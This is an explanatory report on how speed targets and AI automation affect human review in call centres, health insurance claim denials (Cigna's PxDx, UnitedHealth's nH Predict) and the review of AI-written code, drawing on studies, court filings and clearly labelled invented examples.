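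These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the chatbot being much better at simple contacts than at hard ones. If it settled 69% of each kind, the average would stay at 7.3 minutes and the old target would still be fine. A better chatbot could still leave the problem in place. If it settled 60% of the hard contacts, people would be left with 1,900 contacts averaging 10.9 minutes. The true average would probably be higher, because the hard contacts it couldn't settle are likely to be the longest.

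The example also leaves out work the chatbot creates. If agents need one minute per call to read what the customer already told the chatbot, the average rises from 12.5 to 13.5 minutes.

The chatbot settled 6,900 contacts, and if 5% of its answers were wrong, 345 customers got bad information. An agent can correct such an error only if the customer notices it and gets in touch again, so how many errors get corrected depends partly on customers. If all 345 came back with 15-minute problems, they would add 13% to the agents' work. A company that counts every chat without a handover as settled would also record those 345 chats as successes.

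### Whether faster calls solve fewer problems

In another invented example, an agent could settle an enquiry in 15 minutes but is short of time and transfers the customer after 5. A colleague then needs 13 minutes because the customer has to explain everything again. The enquiry has taken 18 minutes of work, but the average handle time is 9 minutes per contact instead of 15. A manager who looked only at handle time would think the transfer had helped.

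*Is the quantity-quality trade-off in call centres a false dichotomy?* (Ellway, 2014) is based on a field study of one large and complex call centre. Ellway watched advisors in 13 teams deal with live calls and interviewed team managers, coaches and centre managers. Speed and quality did work against each other for a single advisor or a single call. But over the customer's whole enquiry, which may involve several calls and teams, good work could also save time, and hurrying could cancel out the time it was meant to save.

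Managers who defend handle-time targets are right that a careful call usually takes longer than a hasty one, but rushing calls doesn't necessarily reduce a centre's total work. Ellway's study is qualitative and covers one centre, so it shows how rushing can fail to reduce the work, but not how often this happens.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the best support agents often ask more questions before they decide what is wrong. This takes longer at first but makes them less likely to spend time solving the wrong problem. A strict target may discourage these questions because they are certain to lengthen the current call, while the time they save comes later, possibly on a colleague's call.

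Better service sometimes also goes with shorter calls. Ledesma and Stutzman, in *Banking Analysis*, compared teams at a Mexican bank's call centre in the first quarter of 2015. The 30% of teams with the best customer-service scores had an average handle time 2.4% lower than the other teams, or about seven seconds on a five-minute call. Their first-contact resolution was 6.1% higher.

They also considered whether good problem-solving, rather than good service in general, explained the result. Among the teams that were best at first-contact resolution, those with high service scores had calls 5.3% shorter than the rest. Teams that scored high on both measures had calls 6.1% shorter than all other teams, and their first-contact resolution was nearly 13% higher.

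The comparison is good evidence that fast teams can also be good ones, but it doesn't show what would happen if a manager told a team to speed up. Skilled agents can be quicker and better than their colleagues and still make more mistakes when they hurry. Some teams may also have received easier calls, which would shorten calls, raise resolution rates and please customers. Ledesma and Stutzman work for Gallup, which had advised the bank's call centre for nearly two years and so had an interest in showing that better service benefits a business.

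Bain, another consultancy, describes a telecom company where agents spent more time with callers, who were then more satisfied and called back less often. Costs per call supposedly stayed the same, which is odd because longer calls normally cost more in wages. Bain gives no figures, and it co-owns the trademark on the satisfaction score it recommends in the same article, so this anecdote deserves little weight.

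Hurrying agents can save the company time even if many customers have to call back. In the chatbot example, keeping the old target cuts a hard call from 15 minutes to 8.3, saving 6.7 minutes. Suppose that a full-length call always solves the problem, and that customers whose problems remain unsolved call back and get a full 15 minutes. The saving disappears only if 45% of the hurried customers call back. If 25% do, the company still spends 20% less time per hard enquiry, although a quarter of the customers with hard problems have to call twice.

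A company that looks only at its own labour costs might therefore choose a target that serves many customers badly. Customers who give up make this worse, because the call centre spends nothing more on them. The company may lose their business, but that loss won't appear in the call centre's budget.

### AI help during the conversation

The best measurements of AI in customer service come from software that advises the agent instead of talking to the customer. In a study published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed about 3 million chats by 5,172 agents at the software company with the bonuses. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses.

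The tool used an early GPT model, further trained on the company's chats. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, but agents could ignore it. On average, they followed a little over a third of the suggestions.

The company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It could train only a few agents at a time, so people on the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change in other agents' results over the same period, adjusting for experience. The table gives their main estimates.

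| Measure | Average before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chats resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | −0.1 (no meaningful change) |

Agents became faster, and the share of problems they solved did not fall. Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased the comparison, but the results were similar for 22 agents the company had picked at random for an early pilot.

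The table also shows why handle time is a poor measure of effort in chat. At 2.4 chats an hour and 43 minutes per chat, an agent completes about 103 minutes of chat every hour, so agents must have been handling between one and two customers at once, on average. An agent under pressure to shorten chats could handle fewer at once, which would lower the average handle time without getting more work done.

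The gains went mainly to weaker and newer agents. The lowest-performing fifth resolved 36% more chats per hour, while the best fifth resolved no more than before. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted these agents, or that they may have accepted a quick suggestion when they would have written something better themselves, which would be a mild form of automation bias.

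With the tool, customers were politer and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new agents quit. Even during outages, when the tool gave no suggestions, agents who had used it did better than before, so they seem to have learned from it.

However, a company that puts a chatbot in front of its agents can't expect the same results. The company in the study assigned each chat to whichever agent was free, regardless of difficulty, so agents still handled both easy and hard chats. In terms of Naito's capacity condition, the tool reduced the time per item, whereas a chatbot at the front reduces the number of items and leaves agents with the longer ones.

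A company can use both. If an assistant shortened each of the 3,100 remaining contacts in the example by 8.5%, the average would fall from 12.5 minutes to 11.5, still far above the old target of 7.3.

It is uncertain whether an assistant would save that much time on the calls chatbots leave to people. In the study, the gains were largest for relatively rare problems, which is a good sign. But the tool made no suggestions when it had too little training data for a situation, and the experienced agents, who would presumably take many of the hardest cases, gained the least. Current models are much more capable than the one in the study, and may handle unfamiliar situations better and help experienced agents more.

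New agents could also find it harder to learn the job, because they would start with the difficult questions once a chatbot has taken the ordinary ones. In the study, new agents without the tool handled both kinds and took eight to ten months to go from about 1.8 resolved chats an hour to 2.5.

### Klarna adds people without replacing its chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Hogg, 2024). The chatbot handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to Customer Experience Dive. It resolved them in under two minutes on average.

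These figures suggest that the chats were mostly easy. Dividing 2.3 million chats among 700 people gives each person about 3,300 a month, or 2.7 minutes per chat for someone who works 147 hours a month. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later gave "did I pay Klarna?" as an example of a question customers had often asked.

The chatbot probably took much less than two-thirds of the work. About 1.15 million chats remained for people, and if those took, say, ten minutes each, the chatbot removed only about 35% of the total work.

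In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organising its customer service, which resulted in "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting students, professionals and entrepreneurs to answer customers remotely on schedules they chose. Siemiatkowski also promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna disputed the view of many commentators that this was a retreat from AI, and its case is the stronger one. Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work* quotes a spokesperson calling the programme "a small test" that would complement the AI. In May 2025 the chatbot was still handling two-thirds of enquiries, and Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left. It had decided that the remaining third of enquiries needed better people, which makes sense if those were the hard ones.

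Accounts of the original cuts also differ. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that Klarna laid off workers, and quotes Forrester analyst Kate Leggett as saying the company lost people with institutional knowledge. Siemiatkowski says nobody lost a job, because the agents worked for outsourcing firms that moved them to other clients. Even if he is right, Klarna lost the agents' experience.

Klarna reported in 2025 that customers were about as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents. The comparison probably makes the chatbot look better than it is, because human agents answered the harder questions. Klarna also said that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch, which is encouraging if the figure covers all customers. If it instead compares the chatbot's customers with those who spoke to human agents, the chatbot's easier questions could explain much of the difference.

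The chatbot's effect on costs is also somewhat unclear. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the chatbot was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million. But Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Its active customers grew by 32% over the same year, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. The chatbot may well have contributed to that fall, though these costs include more than customer service.

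Siemiatkowski has since told the podcast *20VC* about a two-level service in which AI answers the easy questions cheaply and contact with a person becomes a "VIP experience", Customer Experience Dive reports. Klarna now recruits some agents from its own customers, who log in when they want to earn extra money, and it plans to rely less on outsourcing firms. Siemiatkowski says customer satisfaction with these agents is "through the roof".

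Treating human contact as a premium service gives Klarna a reason to allow more time for each conversation. But people who work only occasionally gain experience slowly, and if Klarna paid them per conversation, they would have a strong incentive to hurry.

Klarna is still expanding its use of AI. It has cut its headcount from 7,000 to 3,000, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. On 17 November 2026 it gave a small group of users an AI assistant that helps with shopping, returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

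### Commonwealth Bank miscounts its calls

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest bank, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. According to Cyber Daily, a spokesman said automating simple queries would let staff concentrate on complex ones that need "empathy and experience".

The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. That seems too few to justify the cuts. If the 45 employees each worked 35 hours a week, together they worked 1,575 hours, or 47 minutes for every call the bot removed. At 7.3 minutes a call, the average in the earlier example, 2,000 calls would occupy only about seven people, and at 12.5 minutes, only about 12. Perhaps the bank expected the bot to take many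 more calls later, or the 45 had other duties too.

The employees' union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed the number. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, it says that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It also accuses the bank of repeatedly refusing to be open about its call volumes, and it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

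The two accounts could both be true. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the number that reach staff still rises, for example because the bank has more customers or because some callers return after the bot fails to help them. The bank needed to know how many hours of calls remained for its staff, and it couldn't work that out from the number of calls the bot had answered.

In August 2025 the bank reversed the decision. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant, and it apologised to the staff. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

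The bank seems to have made a staffing mistake similar to the one in the example, but it responded differently. If the union is right, the bank covered the shortfall with overtime and team leaders, and staff could cite this as proof that it had cut too far. If the bank had relied on a strict handle-time target instead, the union would have had much less evidence to show the tribunal.

The reversal saved those 45 jobs, but the bank kept cutting others. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reported further redundancies in September 2026, this time among technology staff. By November the bank was on course to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). That month a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of Australia's four largest banks to a two-day hearing,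 where it was expected to question them about AI and moving jobs abroad.

The bank also uses an AI agent to direct customers to the right support, and in July 2026 it planned to extend the agent beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. If the agent sorts enquiries well, some teams will receive mostly long, difficult ones, and a single handle-time target for the whole bank would be far too strict for those teams.

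## Health insurance claims: doctors who approve denials in bulk and staff told to match a forecast

US health insurers employ doctors to review medical denials before they take effect, so a doctor still has to sign any denial that software proposes. Two large insurers are in court over whether this review is meaningful. The dispute at Cigna is about how little time doctors spent on reviews, while the one at UnitedHealth includes a reported target for how closely staff should match a computer's forecast. Neither case has reached trial, and many of the figures cited about them come from complaints or leaked documents.

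### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it will cover each one. After a patient has a test, the clinic submits a claim with codes for the test and the diagnosis, and software checks whether that pair is on the list. Cigna pays if it is; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to decide whether care was medically necessary.

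ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. At three minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 50 doctors working full-time for the two months.

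Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and then a doctor review, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests themselves. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so Cigna would probably have lost money on each one with an ordinary review. In the earlier cases, quotas cut short checks that were originally meant to be thorough, whereas PxDx made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on each denial from the start.

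Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so they could see that the company was tracking their output. This may not have been a strict quota, because ProPublica doesn't report a required number or a penalty for slow doctors.

The scorecards also allow an estimate of review time that doesn't rely on the 1.2-second figure, which Cigna disputes. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over about 40 working days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average.

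### Cigna's answer

Cigna says critics have misunderstood a simple payment process. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes without artificial intelligence, and said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The process covers about 50 common, low-cost services, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. On its fact page, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that clinics in its network shouldn't bill patients for claims it refuses to pay.

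Cigna gives its fullest legal defence in Danas, Tishyevich and colleagues' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed. It says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It says they could work quickly because specialists had already weighed the medical evidence when writing the policy. Cigna also says its doctors can and do reverse a denial if the patient appeals with information that establishes the need for the test.

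Much of this holds up. Cigna's percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million in two months, which is plausible for a company with 18 million members. A doctor who knows the policy may also need only seconds to confirm that a pair of codes isn't on the list.

But checking code lookups is a poor use of a doctor, because the software rarely gets them wrong. The errors that matter occur when the code list is too narrow for a particular patient or the clinic entered an incomplete diagnosis, and a reviewer can find those only in the patient's file. If Cigna's account of what its medical directors saw is accurate, even a doctor with ten minutes per claim might have caught few of these errors.

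The patient in ProPublica's article, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. The case shows that a slower review can repeat the first mistake, though one case can't show how often PxDx was wrong.

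### What the court has decided about PxDx

On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of a proposed class action against Cigna go ahead. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide whether care is necessary, and Cigna argued that it met this requirement because medical directors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" and called Cigna's reading of the plans an abuse of discretion (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

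The ruling is important for its reading of the plans, but it doesn't establish what the doctors did, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the complaint states a plausible claim. Drozd also dismissed the claim that Cigna owed the patients their benefits, because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He dismissed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. Two claims remain, one that Cigna breached its duties under federal employee benefits law and one under California's unfair competition law.

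By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers had questioned eight of its witnesses, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides agreed, subject to the judge's approval, that the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October to represent all affected members, and that the two sides would argue over that request until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027. The 1.2-second figure still comes only from leaked documents, and Cigna denies it.

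### A forecast of when patients should go home

NaviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as part of the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth began using NaviHealth in July 2019 and bought it in May 2020. NaviHealth's program nH Predict compares a patient in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover with daily nursing or therapy, with a database of about six million earlier patients. It estimates how much the patient will improve, what help they will need at home and how many days they will stay in the facility.

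The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that the company used nH Predict, instead of the doctors its insurance documents had promised, to end coverage for patients like him.

The health news site STAT obtained internal documents on how naviHealth measured its staff. It reported a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had forecast, which the company later tightened to 1%. The 1% target was for 2023, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. (Potter is a former insurance executive and a prominent critic of the industry.)

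A 1% margin is unrealistically tight for a single patient, since it allows only about five hours on a 20-day forecast. The target therefore presumably applied to an average over many patients.

Suppose an employee looks after 100 patients, each with a forecast of 20 days, or 2,000 days in all. The forecast is right for 80 of them, but the other 20 need five more days each. Giving them that time adds 100 days, which exceeds the forecast by 5%. A target of staying within 3% of the forecast allows 60 extra days, enough for 12 of the 20 patients, and a 1% target allows 20 days, enough for four. Employees who meet the target can therefore correct at most 60% of the errors when it is 3%, and at most 20% when it is 1%. An employee who notices none of the errors matches the forecast exactly and meets either target.

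The target does less damage if some forecasts are too long, because patients who go home early offset those who stay late. If the forecast is right on average, staff could in principle correct it in both directions and still meet a 1% target. Even then, an employee whose patients were unusually frail would have to explain why those patients didn't recover on schedule.

### Why more time doesn't help here

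A speed target takes away the time a person needs to disagree with the machine, while a target like naviHealth's penalises the disagreement itself, so the two need different remedies. A content moderator with 19 seconds per post would probably make better decisions with 60. But a naviHealth employee who had a whole afternoon to study a case, and became certain that the patient needed a week more care than forecast, would still have to choose between the patient's needs and the target.

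Moderators' accuracy scores also measure agreement, but with an auditor who looks at the post again. NaviHealth's reported target measured how closely staff matched the forecast itself, even though they were in a position to notice its errors.

Such a target also makes the forecast harder to check. If staff keep patients' stays close to the forecast, it will look accurate even where it is wrong, and the company loses the easiest way to find out. Managers could then sincerely conclude that the model is accurate enough to justify a tighter target.

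Managers can have a good reason to compare staff with a forecast. Long stays are expensive and expose frail people to infections, so a manager may reasonably ask why one employee's patients always stay a week longer than similar patients elsewhere. The comparison is useful when a gap prompts them to discuss the patients, but not when the gap itself is treated as the failure.

### UnitedHealth's denial and the filings of 2026

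A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said nH Predict isn't used to make coverage determinations, as Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports. UnitedHealth's lawyers, Engisch, Grant, Bjorklund and colleagues (2026), support this claim with sworn statements from two naviHealth managers in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery*.

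According to these statements, about 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients and can approve more days but can't refuse them. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still meets Medicare's criteria, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the forecast to help plan discharges and choose when to review whether a stay should continue, though they have the final say on those dates. UnitedHealth therefore argues that coordinators' performance metrics are irrelevant to whether its doctors relied on the tool. It also agreed to hand over documents showing that medical directors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

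This is a strong defence if the doctors judge each case afresh, because a coordinator who refers too many patients then only creates extra work. But coordinators influence which cases the doctors see and when. A coordinator who has to match a forecast has a reason to schedule the review around the predicted last day and to refer the patient instead of approving another week. Coordinators also help plan discharges, so some stays could end early without a formal denial. And if more referrals arrive than 122 doctors can study properly, the doctors will again have too little time for each case. The most useful unpublished figure is probably the number of cases each doctor decides in a day.

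The statements also include a concession that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a prior authorisation request to a medical director. Prior authorisation is the approval an insurer gives before a patient enters a facility. If the doctors read those reports before deciding, they were in the same position as Swaroop and colleagues' participants who saw the advice first. UnitedHealth says the doctors never relied on the reports to deny care.

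In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on the performance evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017, and called the coordinators' records "directly relevant". Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth. The timing suggests a link, but the company changed its contractor, staff and software together, and its lawyers point out that the Senate report also discusses other automated tools. The order explicitly leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

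Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that a judge gave the company until 29 April to hand over the documents. Those documents haven't yet settled the public argument about staff targets. Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), from August, is about insurance premiums and damages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth a new defence and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October. So the 1% target still rests on a press report based on internal documents, and the claim that nH Predict replaced doctors is still an allegation.

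### What reversed denials can tell us

The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both numbers are right, the known reversals amount to fewer than one denial in 500, and nobody has rechecked the denials that patients didn't appeal.

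Even the 0.2% may not apply to these patients. Rogin's PBS News Hour report gives the same share for more than 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million requests that insurers denied in 2023, and won more than 80% of those appeals.

These figures limit what the error rate for all denials could be. Patients appealed about 384,000 denials. Insurers reversed at least 307,000 of them, or 10% of all denials, and upheld about 77,000, or 2%. Nobody knows how many of the 2.8 million denials that patients didn't appeal were wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of them were, to 98%, if all of them were.

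The true error rate is presumably nearer the middle, but the data aren't enough to show where. As with moderation appeals, people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal, though a confused 91-year-old with an excellent case may never file the form. Even the 10% isn't a firm minimum for reviewers' mistakes because, as Cigna points out, some appeals succeed on information the first reviewer never had. To find the true rate, someone independent would have to recheck a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed.

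Low appeal rates also matter because, in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, reviewers check less when errors seldom come back to them. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. For 300,000 denials, that is 15,000 appeals. The other 285,000 denials would create no further work for the company, whether they were right or wrong.

### The laws that followed

California already required a physician or another qualified professional to make any denial on medical grounds, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that rule. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, also bars software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and it requires the professional who decides to consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so Cigna could not avoid it by showing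 that PxDx only matches codes.

Since January 2024, Medicare's rules for private insurers have required a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review a medical denial before the insurer issues it. In guidance that February, the agency that runs Medicare said insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone, which is almost exactly what UnitedHealth is accused of doing.

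Newer state laws go further in some respects. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making denials, wholly or partly. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually and use independent judgement rather than rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Signing 50 claims at once would be hard to defend under that wording. But state laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law takes precedence.

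None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. Since January 2026, Medicare's private insurers have had to answer ordinary prior authorisation requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Patients need those deadlines, but an insurer that is short of doctors can meet them by rushing reviews.

A minimum time per claim would be crude, since some denials are obvious and a doctor could leave a file open while doing something else. A daily limit like the one for Pap slides would be easier to enforce, and would at least have prevented one doctor from denying 121,000 claims in two months. Insurers would then have to hire more doctors or pay more of the small claims, and members would eventually pay some of that cost through their premiums.

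These laws don't mention targets for matching a forecast either. The closest rule is in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, which forbids its private insurers to pay reviewers in ways that encourage them to deny or cut short necessary care. A bonus for matching predicted lengths of stay might well break that rule, but it doesn't cover the patients in the nH Predict case, who are in Medicare Advantage.

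## Software: reviewing AI-written code when output must double

Software companies usually have programmers check each other's changes before they take effect. When AI tools speed up the writing, reviewers have more to read, even if nobody sets them a time target. One company ordered its programmers to double their output, and reversals of faulty changes did not grow as a share of the work. On the face of it, this is the strongest evidence that a demanding quota doesn't have to weaken review.

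### From a change to a release

A programmer edits a separate copy of the program and saves the edits in small bundles called commits. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which proposes adding the change to the main version. A reviewer reads the changed lines, may ask for corrections, and approves. The programmer can then merge (add) the change. From time to time the team packages many changes into a numbered release. If a change causes trouble, somebody can revert (undo) it with another pull request.

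As with patents, approval is the easy option. A reviewer can approve a change with one click and no comment, and a colleague is usually waiting for the approval.

### Twice the pull requests in ten months

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

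The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026, though other methods give smaller effects.

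The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers apparently didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Across the company, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The table takes a company that starts with 100 pull requests and applies the shares that He and colleagues report.

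| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed (with or without a person) | 19 | 260 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, so they hadn't become lazy. But the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention and gave the extra work whatever was left. (Some silent approvals may still have followed a thorough reading that found nothing wrong.)

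The study has no data on how many minutes reviewers spent reading. But changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received 9% more human comments and were just as likely to get a human review, so reviewers weren't approving AI-written code more readily than their colleagues' code.

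Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took more than 63 hours from first commit to merging. At the surge's peak, they took more than 114 hours, and in 2026 the figure was still about 73. The company's overall delays shrank mainly because a smaller share of changes received written human comments. Late in the period, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

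### What a revert can reveal

He and colleagues found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests after the order. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what share of changes were later undone, because new pull requests dilute the reverts of older ones when output grows quickly. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made about 40% more reverts a month than before and 80% more pull requests of all kinds. Customers may therefore have met more broken changes, even if a smaller share of changes broke.

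Programmers also often repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind. The researchers checked whether AI-written changes were causing the extra repairs. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within a week of merging an AI-written change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they may simply have been busier. The test is sensible but coarse, because about 45% of all changes are followed by such a fix anyway, and it misses repairs made by colleagues or after more than two weeks.

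Reverts best reveal errors that people notice quickly and can trace to one change. If a payment page stops loading an hour after a merge, the obvious response is to undo the merge. A missing permission check that lets one customer read another's files may cause no visible trouble until somebody exploits it. Duplicated or tangled code might never fail, but it makes later changes slower and riskier. If a fault surfaces after six months, other changes probably depend on the faulty one, so the team has to write a fix instead of reverting.

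The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025 and reached about 90% by the end of the study in April 2026. Slow-moving faults in most of these changes had less than half a year to appear. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and poor maintainability, and claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

Several things other than good human review could also explain the flat reverts. AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for. The AI-written code may have contained fewer obvious errors. Or human review may never have caught many of the errors that lead to reverts. Software researchers took this last possibility seriously long before AI agents (He and colleagues cite a 2015 paper called *Code reviews do not find bugs*). To choose between these explanations, the company would need to know what share of errors its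 people and its AI tools each caught, before and after the order.

Studies that measure code quality more directly have had mixed results. He et al. cite their own earlier work on open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, which found a short-term gain in speed but a lasting increase in complexity. They also cite 2026 research in which code written by AI agents needed more rewriting later, and a controlled experiment in which developers found code that others had written with AI no harder to extend than code written without it. These studies are about the code, so they don't show how much more a careful reviewer would have caught.

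The company's order also differed from the quotas on patent examiners and content moderators because it set a target for writing code, with no reported limit on review time. Reviewing a colleague's work didn't count toward an engineer's own output, which gave engineers a reason to keep reviews short, but they could still spend an hour on a worrying change. The case is good evidence that a company with generous AI budgets can double its output without a visible surge in breakages, but poor evidence that people kept checking the code, since nearly a third of changes were getting no human review by the end.

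Human review is limited elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations' public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific accounts probably caused it. For accounts that run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

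### Far more code, slightly more software

If people can't review code as fast as AI writes it, output of finished software should grow much less than output of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

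| Measure | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

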